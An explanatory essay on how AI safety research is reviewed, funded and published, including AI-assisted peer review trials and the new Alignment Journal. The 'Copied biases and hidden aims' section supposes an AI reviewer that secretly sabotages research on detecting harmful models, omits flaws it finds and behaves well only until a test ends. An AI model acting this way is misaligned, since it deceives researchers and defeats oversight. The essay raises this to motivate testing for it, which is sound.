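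An experiment at NeurIPS in 2026 may show how much AI helps human reviewers. NeurIPS recruited volunteers and randomly assigned each of their papers to one of three conditions: no AI help, open-ended access to a model, or access with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. NeurIPS had published no results by early December. Hiding the condition improves on AAAI's survey, but the area chairs might still favor longer reviews. Planting errors in a few papers would show whether AI help made the reviews more accurate.

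### Judging importance

In written comments on the AAAI pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. AI models also trailed human researchers in *TASTE*, the study of AI safety proposals. Some kinds of research may be much easier for AI models to judge than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that developers will struggle to automate research if they can't tell whether an AI system has done it well. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them.

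In "number-go-up" research, people mainly ask whether a particular score improved. If a researcher halves the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks, anyone can measure the improvement, as in DARPA's speech recognition contests.

Carlsmith's second kind is "normal science", which includes most experimental work. His examples include a study by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. No single score measures how good this study is, but other researchers can repeat it, and propose and test other explanations. Carlsmith also puts mathematics here, because people have reliable ways to check a proof.

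"Conceptual research" is work that people must judge by thinking and arguing because they can't test it by experiment or proof at the time. Examples include philosophy, long-range forecasting, and many arguments about how future AI systems might go wrong. Carlsmith also includes MIRI's work on logical induction, whose value for safety no proof can settle.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental parts of alignment research. Scientists have a good record of reaching agreement and making progress when they can run experiments. Alignment researchers can run them unusually quickly because they can inspect and alter a model directly instead of waiting for cells to grow. Companies that want AI to do biology or physics will also have to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

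Carlsmith worries more about conceptual work, because philosophers still disagree about old questions and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. Mistakes could also do much more harm, since a company that wrongly concludes a dangerous system is safe may not get another chance. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental work first, then using that work to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find the ones they had missed.

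But Carlsmith may be too optimistic about normal science. Normal science has a good record largely because, after peer review, other researchers try to use a result and drop it if it fails. Reviewers' initial judgments are much less reliable. Among the NIH's better-scored grants, reviewers' scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If AI systems wrote thousands of alignment papers a month, people would have to choose between them long before anyone had tried to build on most of them.

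Carlsmith could answer that alignment experiments are quick to repeat. Repeating an experiment helps show whether its result is true, but the result may still be hard to rank against others. Its importance often depends on whether today's models are a good guide to future ones, which is a conceptual question. Carlsmith accepts that even a case for trusting an automated alignment researcher would be partly conceptual.

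Some recent results look better for AI. The Alignment Journal cites preliminary work by The Unjournal in which the strongest models' overall ratings of papers correlated with human ratings about as well as the human ratings correlated with one another. But there were only about 33 to 45 comparisons, and agreeing with human reviewers doesn't make a model right. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, which used experimental results, the best model beat the human experts. That is a good reason to ask a model which method is likely to work, but it doesn't show that a model can tell a funder which problem most needs solving. The evidence so far supports considering a model's opinion of importance alongside others, but not letting it decide.

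### Copied biases and hidden aims

Developers can train a reviewer model on past papers and their scores, and it then learns to predict what reviewers liked, including their mistakes. If the reviewers marked down highly novel proposals, as the evaluators did in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, the model will too. If developers then test it against scores from the same kind of reviewer, copying this mistake will make it look more accurate. King and Worthington cite similar concerns that models might favour famous authors and institutions.

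Relying on a single model could make these biases worse, much as funders lose independent opinions when they all consult the same experts. If every conference uses the same model and it underrates a good but unusual paper, the authors gain little by submitting it elsewhere. Using several models would help, but only if their developers trained them on different verdicts. Testing models against the known outcomes of old papers, instead of reviewers' scores, would also help.

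AI safety has a further problem because some of its papers are about detecting models with harmful aims. Carlsmith discusses models that might secretly sabotage research to gain power. As a reviewer, such a model could praise a weak detection method or ignore a flaw in it. People can check an error that a reviewer reports, but they have nothing to check when the reviewer leaves a flaw out. Human reviewers also disagree so often that a slightly slanted verdict wouldn't stand out.

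Good results on planted errors wouldn't rule this out, because they show what a model can find, and it might not report everything it finds in a paper that threatens its aims. Carlsmith makes a similar point about an employer whose checks catch a programmer's honest mistakes but might miss bugs the programmer tries to hide. Researchers could plant equally difficult errors in papers on detecting harmful aims and in papers on other subjects, and check whether the model reports fewer in the first group. But a model that recognised the test could still report the errors it found until the test was over.

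None of the experiments at ICLR, AAAI or NeurIPS was designed to look for this kind of sabotage, so nobody knows how likely it is. Until someone tests for it, journals should be especially reluctant to rely on a model's approval of a paper about detecting models like itself.

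## What helps or hinders academic uptake of AI safety research?

Academics have taken up the experimental side of AI safety research much more readily than the conceptual side. A department or conference can judge an experiment on a current model by the standards it already uses for machine learning. An argument about future systems fits those standards less well, and its author may not know where to submit it. Other obstacles include safety researchers' worries about speed and access to models, and the low opinion some of them have of academia.

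### How much safety research is there?

AI safety makes up about 2% of AI research by one count and about 12% by another, which covers only generative AI (systems that produce things like text and images). The lower figure comes from "The state of global AI safety research" (2024), by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with yearly output roughly quadrupling over that time. "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI.

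The two studies cover different years and different kinds of AI, but the definition of safety also affects the results. For example, a university engineer might publish a way to stop self-driving cars from misreading snow-covered road signs. Counting papers like this will make it look as if universities took up safety research long ago, while a count limited to papers on stopping future systems from deceiving their developers will find much less.

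Alignment research had a large literature outside academic publishing. A 2022 collection of this research included 707 arXiv preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. A count of journal and conference papers would miss all the posts.

Counts that combine AI safety and AI ethics research can hide how little researchers in the two subfields work together. *Mind the Gap!*, a 2025 study of both subfields, examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations were between people in the same subfield. A university could therefore publish a lot on AI ethics without its researchers working with anyone in safety.

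It is also hard to say how much of the work comes from universities rather than companies. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six universities and found that the companies were concentrating more on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on problems such as bias in models already in use. But many researchers belong to both groups. For example, Benjamin Van Roy, an editor of the new Alignment Journal, is a professor at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind. His papers could be counted as university work, company work or a share of each.

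Growing numbers may also reflect relabelling of existing work rather than real uptake. In a forum debate, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter predicted that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the word "safety" to the press release. The commenter preferred to fund a particular project, which a donor can judge on its merits. Nobody seems to have measured how much relabelling happens.

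Conferences have started to invite papers specifically on alignment. AAAI gave alignment a special track at its 2026 conference, and Language Log's *Alignment* quotes part of the call for papers, which lists topics such as modelling the preferences of diverse people. The track is better evidence of uptake than a keyword count because the organisers chose to treat alignment as a separate subject.

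### What do the two sides dislike about each other?

According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a report by the organisers of an alignment conference, some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and arrogant, ignore earlier literature and keep redoing work that already exists. Some alignment researchers, in turn, think academics are slow, obsessed with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems or to criticise misleading work in public. The organisers think there is a good deal of truth in both sets of complaints.

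The complaint about ignoring literature is easier to check, because a critic can point to the earlier paper if someone has reinvented a method. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in natural language processing, which studies how computers handle human language, have made this complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability. It also describes a paper that compares research on AI "scheming" with studies of language in apes some 50 years ago. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what they saw. The paper warns that a close-knit group of safety researchers who already expect AI systems to scheme could make the same mistake.

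The complaint that academics avoid the hard problems is more difficult to settle, because it depends on which problems are important. In the forum debate, one commenter argued that academics have to publish regularly, so they study what they can test on current systems and choose subproblems they can solve quickly. An academic could accept this description and still think this is the right way to make progress. The original post took roughly that view, arguing that the need to publish forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that AI safety had too few of these.

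One participant proposed that the safety community create a benchmark for alignment like ImageNet and leave academics to solve it. This would suit academics, who are used to working on shared tasks. But another participant replied that turning a vague worry into a simple, useful problem might be the hardest part.

The participants also disagreed about whether academics had a better record on problems that were already well defined. One pointed out that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability came from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another answered that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both are right, and the answer depends on how much of interpretability research one includes. In the end, the participants partly agreed that people should choose a university, company or nonprofit according to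 the project. That seems more sensible than arguing over which is best in general.

Many academics once found the subject off-putting. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. That has changed, at least among students, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic".

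Student demand puts pressure on supervisors. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why academics in natural language processing had begun to embrace mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Supervisors may take up the research for such reasons without thinking it is good.

### Speed, models and careers

People who expect advanced AI within a few years have a strong reason to avoid slow publishers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". But publishing in a journal doesn't have to delay the research itself. Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint first, which others can use during review, so slow review mostly delays feedback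 and credit.

Writing the paper also takes time, and preprints don't help with that. Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write one. Teaching or faster reviewing could help with some of this. The first answer is harder to address, because researchers who see no use for readers outside their own group have little reason to explain their work to them.

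Access to models gives companies an advantage over universities. Developers keep their best models closed, and training one requires far more computing power than a university has. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced systems. But some company employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics, so the advantage may be smaller than outsiders think. Access also matters much less for theory, because a proof doesn't require a model.

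Companies can also discourage publication. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering, and said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was right. Another former researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These are two people's accounts of one company. If they are typical, outsiders will see a biased selection of its results, and academic reviewers can't correct the bias because they never see the papers that weren't submitted.

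Universities pay less than AI companies. The average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, by Transformer's estimate. Academics have more freedom to choose their subjects, but they need publications that a hiring committee will recognise. An excellent forum post may bring an alignment researcher helpful comments and job offers from safety organisations, but it will do little for an application to a mathematics department. Conference workshops often accept alignment papers, but they don't usually provide a formal publication.

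### Can forum comments replace peer review?

Work that many people want to read gets a fast response on forums. Comments on the Alignment Forum or its parent site, LessWrong, can arrive within hours. They come from people who chose to read the post, and several such readers may catch an error that two assigned reviewers would have missed.

Most work doesn't get this much attention. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an earlier proposal, says that authors who publish only on preprint servers or the forum can find it very hard to get detailed feedback. A lack of comments is also hard to interpret, because readers may have checked the argument and found nothing wrong, or they may have given up after the first page. An editor can at least make sure that someone reads the whole paper.

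One commenter on that proposal doubted that peer review was any better. They had published several physics papers and received only one useful comment from a reviewer, about a typo in an equation. They regarded the rest as gatekeeping. Other authors have received more useful reviews. For example, Open Philanthropy's carefully chosen reviewers found errors in one of MIRI's proofs.

Forums have gatekeepers too. To join the Alignment Forum, an author has to win the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong, and having a professional job in alignment isn't enough. An established professor from a neighbouring field may not want to spend months earning a reputation on a website, especially one that also hosts posts on subjects the professor finds strange or objectionable.

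Much of the best criticism happens in private documents that authors share with people they know. It can be franker than public comments, but newcomers miss out on it, readers of the final paper never see it, and funders and hiring committees can't use it.

### Will public funders pay?

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation began offering academics competitive funding for AI safety research through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a two-year, $20 million programme run in partnership with Open Philanthropy and its close partner, the foundation Good Ventures. That October the NSF announced the first awards, totalling $10.9 million. The programme excluded proposals to make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance, such as their accuracy. Ren and colleagues later worried that gains on safety benchmarks could also come mainly from such improvements.

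The programme showed that a public agency could hold a competition for safety research and find academics to fund. It is weaker evidence that public funders want to support such research themselves, because private donors helped pay for it. The programme was also temporary, with only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. At $10 million a year, it was about 0.1% of the NSF's budget. By comparison, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and Transformer's report.

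The call was also open to engineers who work on robots and other machines that learn, so the awards can't all count as support for alignment research. Transformer says federal agencies still have little interest in funding such research, so most safety organisations depend on donors. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The UK's Alignment Project is a more direct example of public support, although it too has partners outside government.

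### A slow first attempt at a journal

In August 2024 about 120 people attended ILIAD, a conference in Berkeley for mathematical and conceptual work on alignment. The organisers wanted to publish papers from it in a form that academics would respect. They received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and were happy with the quality. But they took more than eight months to publish nine papers. They say the target should have been two months at most.

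The ILIAD organisers took more than twice as long as Hobbhahn's three months despite being free of the usual bureaucracy, which complicates researchers' complaints that academia is slow. They had little experience of reviewing, and the proceedings were nobody's main job. They also assigned each author two papers at random, so authors often had to review work outside their expertise.

The organisers changed several things for the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also paid one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a short guide for readers. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond after the conference. The organisers wondered whether they should have tied payment to the whole discussion, although the first reports may have been prompt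 simply because the conference gave everyone a deadline.

### The Alignment Journal

Some of the same people then set up the Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected authors in early September 2026 and opened to everyone on 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). The journal is meant for work that machine learning conferences tend to overlook because it doesn't raise a score, and that reviewers at journals in older fields may lack the background to judge.

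The journal's eight senior editors come from several research communities. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, and Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London. Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet work on the mathematics of alignment at independent organisations, though Murfet used to hold a permanent post at the University of Melbourne. This mix should help with both sets of complaints, since the board includes editors whose judgement academics already trust and editors who have spent years on the problems alignment researchers study.

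The journal has three main acceptance criteria:

- **Correctness.** Readers should have good reason to believe the claims. Proofs must be right, and authors must give serious caveats a prominent place, such as the abstract.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score doesn't usually do this by itself.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

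Under the third criterion, a reviewer judges a paper's importance by whether some particular group of researchers ought to read it before anything else. That is easier to judge than whether the paper will help humanity survive, and reviewers who disagree about the future of AI might still give the same answer. But they would have to guess what those researchers need, and reviewers at NeurIPS agreed poorly about which papers might have a major impact.

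The editors also want every paper to make a claim that would still matter if any one model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. For example, a finding that a certain chatbot lies in 12% of tests is mostly of historical interest once the company withdraws the chatbot. But a proof that a common way of training models always leaves some lies undetected would matter for the next model too. For this reason, the editors will reject most benchmark papers without review, along with evaluations of models that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance.

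"Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents", one of the first papers under review, illustrates the kind of work the rule favours. It examines when a person can safely let a panel of AI systems approve another system's actions, even if none of the panel shares the person's goals. In a simple case, the person values speed and safety equally, while one AI reviewer judges actions only by speed and the other only by safety. If both must approve, any action that passes makes neither speed nor safety worse, so the person can't end up worse off. If one approval is enough, the first reviewer can approve a fast but dangerous action.

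A mathematician could check the general version of this result without believing that AI is dangerous, and that check would cover most of the correctness criterion. To judge the result's value, a referee has to decide whether developers will ever know enough about their AI reviewers' goals to use it, and competent referees might well disagree about that.

The rule is harder to apply to experiments. The journal welcomes "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", but each of those studies depends on particular models. The insecure-code study that Carlsmith cites fails the rule if it claims something only about the models it tested. It probably passes if it claims that narrow training can have broad effects, but a few models may not be enough to support that claim. Reviewers will have to prevent authors from stating their results more generally than the evidence allows,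 which the rule will tempt them to do.

The journal's policy could also discourage replications. In an early discussion with readers, one of the editors said that the journal didn't yet plan to publish replications of experiments, mainly to keep its scope narrow. Its published scope does include refutations. If the journal accepts refutations but not confirmations, researchers who repeat an experiment will hope that the original result doesn't hold up, and they will get no credit for showing that it does. Alignment papers already seem to cite few independent checks.

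### What would a review pay?

The journal pays reviewers. In April 2026 its editors published a tentative scale, which they described as a starting point. A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. For an ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished within three weeks, this gives

$100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600

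The basic payment would double for an excellent review, and the reviewer who wrote the abstract would get another $300. An excellent review of the same paper within two weeks, with the abstract, would therefore earn

(2 × $500) + (2 × $100) + $300 = $1,500

By late October the journal's home page promised payment and a bonus for early reviews but gave no amounts, so the actual rates may differ. Even the lower figure is generous, since most journals pay nothing. The Unjournal's *How to get involved* offers at least $200 for an evaluation, or $400 for experienced evaluators, with prizes meant to bring the average to at least $450.

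The editors think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce, and the $1,000 to $5,000 that many open-access journals charge authors to publish. Two ordinary reviews at $600 each and an abstract would cost $1,500, so the budget leaves room for a third reviewer or several excellent reviews.

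There is good evidence that money can make reviewers faster. In "What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?", Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) report an experiment with 1,500 reviewers at the *Journal of Public Economics*, in which offering $100 for a report within four weeks cut the median review time by about eight days, with little or no effect on quality. This supports the speed bonus but is weaker evidence about whether a larger payment would make people read more carefully.

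The bonus for excellence is riskier. On a 20-page paper it is worth $500, more than a reviewer could earn by being early. To decide who deserves it, the editors have considered using the opinions of authors and other reviewers as well as their own. At NeurIPS, raters favoured padded reviews and authors preferred positive ones, so a reviewer might earn the bonus by padding a review and making it positive. The editors know that payments can have perverse effects, and say they will change or abandon the scheme if that happens.

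Payment per page also makes long papers more expensive to review. The editors accept this because long papers take more work, and they hope it will discourage journals from wasting reviewers' time on long papers with little content. The policy could disadvantage a difficult new theory that needs 80 pages, since each standard review would cost at least $1,700.

### Finding reviewers and telling readers what they thought

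The journal lists papers publicly once they pass an initial check, and anyone can volunteer to review them. SciPost Physics, a successful newer journal, does something similar. Volunteers are likely to be interested in the paper, which random assignment at ILIAD couldn't ensure, but they may also be the author's friends or rivals. The editors argue that this is probably less of a problem than letting authors suggest reviewers, which many journals do. They will assess volunteers' expertise like anyone else's and usually plan to invite at most one reviewer suggested by the author.

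The editors are also developing software that uses language models to suggest reviewers. Existing tools often use citations to infer which subjects are related. If economists and alignment researchers study the same problem under different names and never cite one another, these tools will treat their work as unrelated. A language model might detect that the problem is the same. The editors report some encouraging anecdotes but no test results. A bad suggestion does little harm, because an editor can ignore it.

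The journal will allow reviewers to use AI and may give them a report from a specialised AI reviewing service, which costs about $30 to $50 per paper. It plans to share the report only after reviewers have submitted their own reviews. This should prevent the report from shaping every reviewer's first impression, although a reviewer could still use the same service privately.

Each accepted paper will come with a reviewer abstract, which the journal now calls a review summary. It should explain the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote one at ODYSSEY for a paper on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Herrmann warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. Herrmann thought the paper's real contribution was to make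 the idea of a "fair" decision problem more precise.

A summary like this could help an outside evaluator more than the journal's decision to publish. A funder who can't follow the proofs can still learn which assumptions matter and ask another expert about them. But authors have some control over the wording, because they can withdraw the paper if they strongly object. The editors feared arguments about this at ODYSSEY, but there were very few. Rejected papers don't get a summary, so readers won't learn what reviewers found wrong with them.

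The editors also want to give awards to the best papers, which would let them accept a fairly wide range of work and still attract strong authors. They admit that much of the journal's prestige would then depend on a process that is less open and harder to appeal. The NeurIPS committees' disagreement over which papers to highlight is another reason for caution.

### Objections to the journal

Paying reviewers creates new conflicts of interest. An editor could choose friends or rate their reviews as excellent, and academics might see the payments as a way for a small community to share out donors' money. The editors raised both problems themselves, and have since said that a member of the advisory board can act as an ombudsman for complaints against editors. This helps only after someone has noticed a problem. Publishing how much each editor paid people they had worked with would make problems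 easier to notice.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories usually can't accept payment for reviewing, and neither can many foreign students. The journal will offer to donate their fee to charity instead, though the editors accept that this is a weaker incentive. The journal could therefore end up relying more on reviewers from companies and nonprofits, when it particularly wants to attract academics and public researchers.

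A reader of the journal's first announcement said it seemed addressed to LessWrong rather than ordinary academics, citing phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact". An editor replied that this was just how they tended to talk and promised to use more conventional language. The later description of the journal's scope is much plainer. Tone is easy to fix, but the reader also thought the announcement assumed some beliefs that are common on LessWrong and unusual elsewhere. Academics will probably judge whether the journal itself assumes them by which papers it accepts.

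The journal's scope may be a bigger obstacle. For now, it is unlikely to review papers on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI, how people interact with it, or the security of models. The editors say they can only review a subject well if one of them knows it, and that they may add more subjects later. In the early discussion, one editor also worried that a new journal could look "soft" if it published in areas with less objective standards. These are sensible reasons to start small, but the journal will do little to bring safety and ethics researchers together while it excludes most of what ethics researchers write.

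The journal also depends on donors who are close to the field. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the journal's first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional money. If either fund later treats publication in the journal as a sign of quality, it will partly be relying on a judgement it helped pay for. The editors want a broader group of funders and plan to turn the journal into an independent nonprofit.

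When a reader asked about money from AI companies, an editor said the risk of bias probably outweighed the benefit, though the journal might consider donations from individual employees. Company staff already have some influence without giving money. Van Roy is a senior editor, and the advisory board includes researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although advisers don't normally handle papers. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the journal of a lot of expertise, so clear rules about who may handle which paper matter more. As of April, the editors had not yet written their conflict-of-interest policy.

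It is too early to tell whether academics will use the journal. On the day it opened to everyone, its home page listed four papers under review, which together had three of the nine reviewers they needed, and two of them had none. The first invitations had gone out only weeks earlier, so these numbers are weak evidence of how quickly the journal will work. The editors have promised to publish figures on how long reviews take and how satisfied authors are. It would also help to know how many authors and reviewers had never published on alignment before, because the journal could be fast without drawing new researchers into the field.
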